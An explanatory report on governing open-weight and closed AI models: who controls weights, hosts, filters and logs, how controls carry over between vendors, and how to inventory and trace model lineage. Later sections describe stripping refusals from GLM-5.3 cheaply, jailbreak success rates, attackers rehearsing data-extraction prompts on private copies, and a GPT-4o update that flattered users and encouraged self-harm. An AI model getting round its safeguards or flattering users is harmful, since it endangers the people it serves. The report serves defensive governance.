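# Governing open-weight and closed AI models with controls that work across vendors

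## How companies get AI models, and who can control them

An AI model that answers questions or writes computer code is a very large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. Few companies train such a model themselves. Most get one from a developer, the organisation that trained it, and become its deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work or products. The host is whoever runs the model on servers, which may be the developer, a cloud company, a specialist firm or the deployer itself. Many companies now use several models from several hosts at once. Governing these models means deciding which controls to place on each (filters, logs, permissions, approvals, contracts) and knowing which will still work after one model replaces another. Much of that depends on who holds the file of numbers.

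### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. After that they stay fixed, and each answer comes from a long calculation that combines them with the user's text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. Its file is about 61 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick, and the model fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

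Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking the developer, study its internal calculations, keep one version for years, or pass the copy on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. The weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on. A customer without the weights can send text to a host and read what comes back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune through the service, but the altered weights stay on the host's machines, and the customer cannot keep the model running if the host withdraws it.

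Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay with the vendor or its chosen hosts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale of seven steps, from least to most open: models that outsiders cannot use at all, chat applications, access for other software, fine-tuning through a service, downloadable weights, weights published with their data and code but with restrictions on use, and the same without restrictions.

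Only the most open models on that scale are open source in the strict sense, although people often use the term for anything downloadable. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because their licences restrict use and Meta does not publish the training code. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but its model card covers the training data in one short paragraph, so it too is open-weight rather than open source. Many open-weight licences are custom-written, and the law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that they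 may limit commercial use or volume, or forbid using the model's output to train a competitor.

### Five routes into a company

The simplest way to get a model is through the developer's own service. The deployer opens an account, and its software sends requests to the developer's servers through an API, a connection meant for programs. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and repair or withdraw a model for everyone at once. For example, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). This control can also cause problems for deployers that need a model to stay the same. Dongha, who leads responsible AI at the British bank NatWest, lists silent updates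 among the reliability risks of closed models in *Open-source, open-weight or closed source AI?* (2026).

A cloud marketplace puts another company between the developer and the deployer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs one called Bedrock, and copies each developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Developers therefore cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. They can still set conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires human review of traffic to three of its models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does any reviewing itself. A customer that has not agreed to this gets an error message unless AWS has granted an exemption. Previously, customers had to use a setting that sent the data to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on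 Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now labels that setting legacy and shares no content with developers.

Different companies operate the models in Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry. Microsoft operates the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, InfoQ (2026) reported, while Anthropic operates Claude. Anthropic does so even when Claude runs on Azure machines and the customer pays through a Microsoft invoice, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A deployer therefore has to ask who operates each model, because the invoice may not identify the operator.

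Companies can also get an open-weight model through a third-party host, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access, often without dealing with the developer. Marketplaces can be hosts too. Bedrock, for example, offers gpt-oss alongside its closed models. The deployer gets a service much like a closed one, possibly with support and contractual protections, and can take the same weights elsewhere if it dislikes the host. Its prompts still go to an outside company, so it would have to host the model itself to get the benefit Dongha attributes to open-weight models, which is keeping data inside the organisation.

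Self-hosting means that the deployer downloads the weights and runs them on machines it controls. The developer does not need to be involved after that. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight releases, lists local data storage, customisation and control over version changes as benefits of open weights, but notes that the adopter takes on deployment and maintenance. According to Cooley, that work includes access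 controls, usage monitoring, content safeguards and fixing security flaws, and the deployer may have no vendor's promise to cover legal claims over the output.

The fifth route is a model inside a purchased product, where the deployer may never have chosen a model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can use Anthropic's models. Microsoft turned them on by default for most commercial customers outside the UK, EU and EFTA countries, but administrators can turn them off. A separate setting covers Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft turns it on by default even in Europe for customer accounts created after 25 March 2026. With this setting on, the processing happens outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to handle European customers' data within the region.

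Microsoft documents the arrangement, but not every vendor does. When Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer routed the tool's traffic through a debugging server and found Kimi's name in the request. A Cursor co-founder later called the omission a mistake. Composer 2 is a derivative model, meaning it was made by modifying another model. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cases like this help explain why the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used but that much of this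 use is hard to track.

### Five control points

On every route, a control can act at one of five points:

- the weights, through safety training, fine-tuning or the choice of version;
- the host's service, through identity checks, misuse monitoring and account bans;
- the text in and out, through filters and logs;
- the actions taken, when the model works as an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or a command line;
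- the organisation's own procedures, such as testing before launch, sign-off and incident response.

The route largely settles who holds each point.

| Control point | Developer's own service | Cloud marketplace (closed model) | Third-party host of open weights | Self-hosting | Model inside a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer; the cloud company may hold a copy | Host, and anyone else who downloads them | Deployer, and anyone else who downloads them | Product vendor or its supplier |
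| Host's service | Developer | Cloud company or developer, depending on the model | Host | Deployer | Product vendor or its supplier |
| Text in and out | Deployer and developer | Deployer and whoever operates the model | Deployer and host | Deployer | Product vendor; deployer through any settings offered |
| Actions | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Product vendor; deployer through the permissions it grants |
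| Procedures | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

A company that moves from a closed service to hosting its own model gains control of the weights and the hosting service, and keeps the control it already had over text, actions and procedures. A company that buys a finished product can adjust only what the vendor allows. In every case the deployer remains in charge of its own procedures, but Dongha warns that vendor contracts can leave employees assuming that the provider is responsible for failures.

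An organization can hold a control point and still have ineffective controls there. Bengio and colleagues report that filters and monitors prevent many accidental harms but often fail against attackers who design inputs to evade them, and that human reviewers tend to trust AI systems too much.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is protection trained into the weights, such as training to refuse harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is protection that whoever runs the model places around it, such as a filter, a monitoring team or a ban on an abusive account. A customer of a closed service receives both and may never notice that they are separate, but a downloaded model comes with only the model-level safeguards. OpenAI explains in the gpt-oss card that it chose the name "model card" over "system card" because other people would build the systems around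 these models. It adds that companies will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match those in its own products. A deployer that moves from OpenAI's service to gpt-oss still gets a model trained to refuse harmful requests, but has to replace the system-level safeguards.

How well those replacements work depends on whom they have to stop. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can publish filters along with its weights, but that a user who has the model can easily switch them off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which sorts safeguards by how much control they require over the environment where the model runs, likewise concludes that access rules and controls on inputs and outputs cannot restrain malicious users of open weights. Both points are correct about a person with a private copy, but not about someone typing into a retailer's chatbot, who cannot reach the server where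 the filter runs. The retailer can therefore enforce a filter on its customers as firmly with an open-weight model as with a closed one.

Discussions of open weights often confuse two risks. The first is harm to the deployer and its customers, such as a wrong answer, a leaked record or an agent that deletes the wrong files. The second is harm done by strangers who obtain the same model, strip out its refusals and use it for fraud or something worse. A deployer's filters, logs and permissions address only the first risk. Airbnb's decision to run Qwen, for example, has little effect on the second, because strangers can download the model either way. The second risk can still affect a deployer, even one that buys only closed models, because attackers may use public weights to look for weaknesses that similar closed models share, as Bengio and colleagues note.

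### What happens to a control when the model changes

A control carries over if it still works after the deployer replaces the model. Whether it does depends largely on the access it needs. Deployers cannot use a technique that reads or edits weights on a closed model, but a technique that needs only the text can work wherever they can see that text.

Some controls carry over unchanged from one model to another because they don't depend on how a particular model behaves. If an agent's database account has no permission to delete customer records, the agent cannot delete them through that account, whichever model it uses.

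Other controls carry over after recalibration. For example, a classifier might give each answer a risk score between 0 and 1 and block anything above 0.8. It will run on any model's text, but someone chose the 0.8 threshold by looking at the old model's answers. If a new model has a blunter style, its harmless answers might often score above 0.8, or its harmful answers might be phrased in ways that score only 0.7. The deployer has to measure the errors again and perhaps change the threshold.

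When a company switches models, it loses any controls that belong to the old model or to the service around it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that when a classifier flags traffic to one of OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically for abuse. The rule exempts gpt-oss, so a company that switches from a closed OpenAI model to gpt-oss on Bedrock loses that check, even though it keeps the same cloud provider and account.

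## Why a mix of models is hard to track and control

Companies change models so often that they risk losing controls in this way every month. Vercel runs a gateway, software that passes an application's requests to whichever model the application specifies. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the thousands of teams that sent more than 10 million tokens through the gateway in both June and July 2026. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Three in four of these teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Models added to the gateway within the previous six months handled 81% of July's tokens.

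Large applications also use many models at once. Most applications with more than a million requests used at least 11, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026), which covers data up to May.

### How much of the mix is open-weight

Published estimates of the open-weight share run from 4% to 78%. Vercel saw it rise from 7% of tokens in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*), and its index put the share above 70% by October (heise online, 2026). OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through one connection, reported an even higher share by late November in its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Databricks, a data company that runs a gateway for businesses, reported 7.3% in July and 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

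Surveys by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures suggest instead that companies' API use is concentrated among three vendors. Menlo's 2025 report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of US companies' API use. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), citing Menlo's next report, put the same three vendors' share at 95% a year later.

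| Count | Whose use it covers | Unit | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, via Gillin | Applications using Vercel's gateway | Tokens | 7% in December 2025, 56% in August 2026 |
| OpenRouter | Developers and companies buying through OpenRouter | Tokens | 31% in early December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 |
| Databricks, via Blake | Businesses using Databricks' gateway, and only the models Databricks hosts | Tokens | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November 2026 |
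| Menlo, via 岳 | US companies, estimated with a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers | Tokens and spending | 19% of tokens and 4% of spending in September 2026 |

Much of the gap between these numbers comes from price. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) calculates from those shares that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. Price also explains Menlo's two figures. At its average prices, 19 million open-weight tokens cost about $2.50 and 81 million closed tokens cost about $57, so open-weight models account for roughly 4% of spending. Tully and colleagues describe their 88% as a share of use, but in their notes they define it as a share of estimated dollars spent.

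Token counts are biased toward agents, which resend earlier instructions, files and results with every step. An average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. A model's share of tokens therefore mostly reflects how much agents use it. A chatbot that answers thousands of customers a day may use only a small fraction of the tokens that a few busy programming agents use.

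Estimates of open-weight use also depend on which customers are counted. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Vercel's August index also counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it leaves out gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen.

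Databricks includes those families, and its data come from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). But its open-weight share leaves out requests that its gateway passes to outside providers, such as those customers send to Claude through their own Anthropic accounts. This omission probably makes the open-weight share look larger.

Databricks also tracks how many companies use several providers, but that count can mislead anyone interested in controls. Databricks counts GPT and gpt-oss as one provider, so a company that uses both a closed OpenAI model and self-hosted gpt-oss can appear to have a single provider, even though the two need different safeguards. The count also includes every provider a company has used since 20 July 2026, so a brief trial of a second provider is enough to put a company in the group with two or more.

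All these organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. Vercel, OpenRouter and Databricks sell gateways, and Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. The gateway counts leave out any model that a company runs on its own servers without a gateway, and spending estimates tend to miss it too, because the company pays the developer nothing. A company can't work out its own mix of models from these figures, so it has to do its own count.

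### Three companies in a congressional inquiry

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months examining companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The two Republican chairmen who wrote the report argue for restrictions, including a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work.

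The committees called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reported that none of the companies immediately answered a request for comment. The figures are still useful because most come from the companies themselves, but they do not show how common such use is.

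Airbnb's assistant, one of the two customised Qwen models described earlier, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny reported that the models run on a US service provider's infrastructure. Alibaba trained the original weights, Airbnb customised them, and the provider supplies the machines. Airbnb has never paid Alibaba, so searching Airbnb's invoices for AI developers would not reveal its use of Qwen.

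DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers, IANS reported. The company had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That count leaves out families below the threshold, and a single family can contain many sizes and versions, so the number of separate models may be well above 25.

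DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. The software around the model causes the delay. Other parts of the system may depend on the exact format of the model's answers, or staff may have tuned thresholds and instructions to its behavior. A company that records only which models it uses will not know which ones it could replace quickly in an emergency.

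Buyers could not tell from the name Composer 2 that Anysphere had built it on a Moonshot model. The base model can also change between versions of a product. In December 2025, Tully and colleagues wrote, citing press reports, that Cursor's internal model was built on Qwen. If that is right, a customer who recorded this in December would have had an outdated record by March.

Bot Mutiny also quotes the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of business use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same file every night. Better numbers are hard to get because, as the chairmen write in their foreword, anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without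 disclosing where it came from.

### What differs between vendors

Even a company that knows every model it uses has to set up the same control differently for each one. Suppose a bank wants to count how often its models refuse a customer's request. It would need to detect refusals in three ways. Anthropic's interface can mark an answer with a stop code meaning "refusal" when its classifiers intervene. Microsoft's Azure service returns an error if its filter rejects the request before the model answers. A self-hosted open-weight model usually writes a sentence such as "I can't help with that", and closed models often do the same.

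The models also differ in what they refuse and in how those refusals can be adjusted. Google lets Gemini customers set blocking thresholds for several categories of harm. A downloaded model has no such settings unless the deployer adds a filter. Some differences appear only under particular conditions. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that tested the same models only on ordinary programming tasks would not notice this problem.

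Logs from different vendors can look alike but measure different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the input tokens each request used, and both charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. OpenAI's input total includes cached tokens, whereas Anthropic reports them in separate fields. A company that copies both totals into one "input" column will undercount its Claude traffic, perhaps severely for agents that resend the same files. Any spending limit or misuse alarm based on that column would then be too loose for Claude.

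Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Deployers of gpt-oss can read all of it, while OpenAI's closed reasoning models have typically returned only a summary. A monitor that scans the full reasoning for signs of trouble would lose its input if the deployer switched from gpt-oss to one of these closed models. OpenAI also warns gpt-oss deployers in the model card to filter the reasoning before showing it to users, because it may contain material that breaks the company's usual safety policies.

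Data retention can vary even within one cloud account, as with Bedrock's 30-day rule for certain Claude models. Model names can also be ambiguous. OpenAI has offered both dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a plain name, gpt-4o, which it can point to a newer version. If a log records only the plain name, a reader can't tell which version produced an answer. Identifying a downloaded model requires a record of the exact revision of the files and any compression the host has applied.

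Hosts can change how an open-weight model behaves without changing its name. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b a mathematics exam on different hosts. The model scored about 93% on several hosts but 80% on Azure. An Azure engineer explained that old serving software had ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so requests for high effort had run at medium. Microsoft fixed the fault, but customers could not have found it from the model's name or published weights.

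*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such differences from text alone. The method collects many answers to the same prompts from a host and from a reference copy of the weights, then uses a statistical test to judge whether both sets could have come from the same model. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the reference weights. The test needs a trusted copy for comparison, so it can't be used on most closed models. It also doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a different setting or another model. The difference may not make the answers worse.

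### Forty-eight configurations or fourteen parts

Because of these differences, a company that uses 6 models and applies 8 controls to each has 6 × 8 = 48 configurations to write and maintain. A seventh model adds 8 more.

Alternatively, the company can write each control once in a common format and give each model an adapter, a small program that translates its requests, answers and error codes into that format. The company then maintains 14 parts, made up of 6 adapters and 8 shared rules, and a seventh model adds one adapter. In the bank's case, the three adapters would detect refusals differently but log them with the same word, so one rule could count them all. The reduction grows with the number of services. If the company uses each of its six models on two hosts that need separate handling, it must maintain 96 configurations without adapters, or 12 adapters and 8 rules with them.

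The count of 14 covers only software parts and leaves out much of the work. If three of the eight rules depend on a score threshold, like the 0.8 cut-off described earlier, the company still has to check each threshold against each model, which adds 18 measurements. An adapter also cannot supply what a vendor withholds. If a service returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the adapter cannot recover the rest, and if a host keeps prompts for 30 days, a shared rule against retention has no effect on the host's copy.

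### Finding the models and giving them owners

A company can apply shared rules only to the models it knows about, so the first step is to find them. No single search covers all five routes into a company. Invoices and cloud bills reveal most paid services, while network logs can show undeclared connections to model providers. A scan of the company's code can find the keys and software libraries used to connect to those providers. To find self-hosted models, staff can look for large weight files, downloads from model repositories and unexplained use of data-centre chips.

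Many models are inside purchased products, where they are harder to find. Tully and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies bought 76% of their AI uses rather than building them. They also attributed 27% of spending on AI applications to products that individual users adopted first, and thought the figure might be close to 40% if it included tools that employees paid for with personal cards, whose bills never reach the purchasing department. A company can ask its vendors which models their products contain, check the administrator settings, and ask staff what they use. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if they won't get into trouble for admitting to an unapproved tool.

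Inspecting a product's traffic, as the developer did with Cursor, can also sometimes reveal which model it uses, but the vendor may keep the model's name on its own servers.

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Models can learn another company's name from their training text, and a vendor can instruct its model to use a brand name.

The results go into an inventory. The most useful entry covers one model version, on one host, for one purpose, because a change to any of these can change the controls. For Airbnb, the assistant and the summariser would be two entries, although both come from Qwen. Each entry needs at least:

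- the exact version, the host and the developer of the base model;
- the data the model receives and the tools it can use;
- the controls that apply and the date of the last test;
- the model that would replace it and how long the change would take;
- a named owner.

The owner is responsible when any of the other lines becomes wrong. The role often takes two people, one from the business side who can decide to stop using the model and an engineer who can carry out the decision. If nobody will own a model found during discovery, the company has a good reason to switch it off. The company also has to repeat discovery regularly, because an inventory from June would have missed much of the switching that Vercel saw in July.

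### Bills of materials

An inventory records what a company believes it is using. For products and derivative models, the company needs information from the supplier. An AI bill of materials can provide this as a machine-readable list of the models, data and software inside a product, with their origins. IANS reported that the House chairmen want buyers to have one so they can identify the models behind a product. The idea builds on formats that software companies already use. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX added an AI section in 2024.

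For Cursor, such a list might start with the product and its version number. The next level would name Composer 2 and its supplier, Anysphere. The level below that would name Composer 2's ancestor, Kimi K2.5, with Moonshot's name, the licence and the revision. If Kimi K2.5 had a security flaw, a licence change or a new legal restriction, a bank with lists like this from all its suppliers could search for the model's name and find every affected product in minutes. Without the lists, it would have to write to each vendor and wait.

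The entry for a model file can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Two copies with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a deployer can compare hashes to confirm that it received the listed version. Even slight fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so a hash can't show which model a file was derived from. A digital signature can show who published a file, but not what they made it from. For a closed model, the customer has no file to check, and the entry is only the vendor's statement of a name, a version and perhaps a date.

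A bill of materials is therefore only as accurate as the supplier's knowledge and honesty allow. A vendor may not know that the model it bought was derived from another. On Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, uploaders can fill in a field naming the base model, but nothing guarantees that the entry is complete or correct. Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and could have left it out of a bill of materials too.

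### Testing whether one model descends from another

Lineage tests give a buyer evidence that does not depend on the supplier's word. The strongest ones need the weights of both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that training starts from random numbers. The order of the units inside a model's layers is arbitrary, so shuffling them consistently does not change the model's answers. If two models were trained separately, the first should resemble the second no more closely in its real order than in a shuffled one.

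The test measures how closely two models resemble each other, then repeats the measurement with 99 shuffled copies of the first model. If the models were unrelated, the first model in its original order would match the second better than all 99 shuffled copies only about once in 100 tests. Zhu and colleagues tried their approach on all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

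This exact test assumes that both models have the same design, and someone hiding a model's ancestry can defeat it by shuffling the model's internal units before publishing. A second version compares how the two models' units respond to text. It tolerates shuffling and differences in design but doesn't give an exact error rate. Both versions are useful to a company that hosts a model itself and doubts its supplier's account of the model's ancestry. The company can't use either on a product like Cursor, because the vendor keeps the weights of Composer 2.

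*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the output of two models to judge whether one was derived from the other. The researchers gave both models the same openings of text and counted how often they chose the same next token. Even unrelated models agree fairly often (almost any competent model will continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris"), so the researchers also measured how often the suspected descendant agreed with a set of unrelated models. They concluded that it was a descendant only if it agreed with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

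On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the models that the test identified as descendants really were, and it found 80–90% of all the descendants. These rates depend on how many related models the collection contains. If a company screened hundreds of products and only two or three were derivatives, false alarms could easily outnumber correct identifications.

The models in that study had at most 4 billion weights, while Gillin describes open-weight models with nearly 3 trillion. A commercial product also adds hidden instructions and filters, and a tester may not be able to see the model's raw next token. Above all, the method can identify a parent model only if the tester includes it in the comparison. Someone would have to think of Kimi, for example, before comparing it with Composer 2.

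Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. US agencies have accused six leading Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. A test based on output might wrongly indicate that one model was built from the other, while a test of the weights would probably show no connection. The difference matters to deployers because a model fine-tuned from Kimi may inherit its licence terms and any weaknesses hidden in its weights. A model distilled from Kimi has its own weights, but it may be unclear whether its developer was allowed to use Kimi's answers.

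## What changes when the weights are public

If a bank finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can report the flaw to the vendor, who can fix the model for every customer at once. A bank that runs a downloaded model has to deal with the flaw itself. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can modify the model, and the developer can't recall it, repair other people's copies or see what people do with them. The bank may be glad that no vendor can withdraw its model, while the police would like someone to withdraw the copy a criminal is using.

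### Removing safeguards on purpose

Companies often choose open weights because they can modify them. Airbnb customised Qwen for its support work, and a security team might want a model that doesn't refuse to discuss malicious code. Other people modify models to remove their refusals. In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen put the price of doing this at "a few thousand dollars in compute" for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai.

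That model is GLM-5.3, and the price matches the cost of a test that Anthropic published in September 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400, to make a version that refused only 2–12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original. The altered model did just as well on science questions, and Anthropic estimated that a team with practice could make one for about $1,200.

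Only one person has to pay for the modification, so if someone spends $4,400 and 1,000 others download the result, the cost works out to $4.40 per download. Vonk writes that modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Z.ai does not dispute the general problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish it for people who could not have done so themselves.

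Those people still need a computer that can run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they take up 640 gigabytes, about ten times the size of the larger gpt-oss file. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Vonk is less reassured, because anyone can rent the hardware.

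Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The downloaded model includes the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

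*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The Anthropic team got past its refusals in 64–100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison partly reflects differences in access, since Vonk notes that two of the three techniques are impossible through Anthropic's service. Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. But the US standards agency NIST, which has no models to sell, also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

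Removing the safeguards from one copy of a model doesn't change the copy that a company runs. The company's main new problem is that an attacker can practise on an identical model in private. Someone who wants to trick a retailer's chatbot into revealing customer data can try thousands of prompts on their own copy, then use the one that worked. The retailer's logs would show one strange request instead of thousands, and no host would have seen the failed attempts that might have led it to ban the account. The attacker can't practise against the retailer's filters and permissions this way unless the retailer also uses unmodified ones from a public download.

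### Weakening safeguards by accident

Companies can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even when they don't mean to. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests before the training and about 16% afterwards.

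Suppose a shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them are harmful requests. If the model complies with 1% of harmful requests, it gives one harmful answer a day, and at 16% it gives 16. The shop might not notice, because it fine-tuned the model to answer questions about deliveries and would naturally test it on those.

A likely explanation is that the same weights control both helpfulness and refusal, so fine-tuning a model to do what users ask can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues list merging two models, removing parts of a model and compressing it among the other changes that can defeat safeguards in the weights. A host may have compressed a model before the deployer receives it.

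Customers of closed models face the same problem if the vendor lets them fine-tune. Qi and colleagues found a similar decline in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. But the vendor may still run its own filters around the altered model.

Refusal training therefore does not reliably carry over, even from a model to its fine-tuned version. The company has to repeat its safety tests after every modification, using the same harmful requests so that it can compare the results. It can also mix examples of proper refusals into its training data, which reduces the damage but doesn't remove the need to test.

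### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers can make a model harder to misuse by never teaching it dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than just remove its refusals. The models still resisted this kind of attack after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and filtering did not make them worse on unrelated subjects. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, Casper and colleagues note, but it also removed many harmless documents.

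The results depend heavily on how the developer does the filtering. OpenAI researchers found that their filtering made little difference to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering may also be hard to apply to hacking, because defending software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. A model can also use information it never learned if a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool retrieves it.

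Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model's safeguards so hard to remove that an attacker would do almost as well to train a new model. The results so far are poor. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of further training often undo these methods, and that developers' own tests have sometimes made them look more durable than they were. "Unlearning" is supposed to erase dangerous knowledge, but researchers restored that knowledge by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. A company that fine-tunes such a model for customer service could therefore reverse the unlearning by accident.

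A deployer can't add either protection to a model it downloads, except at great expense. It can ask whether the developer filtered the training data, but filtering mostly protects the public. A support assistant trained without data on pathogens can still insult a customer or leak an address.

### No recall and no automatic repair

OpenAI ran the only copies of GPT-4o, so in April 2025 it could withdraw an update that made the model flatter users. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A repository can delete a dangerous model's page and a cloud company can stop offering the model, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

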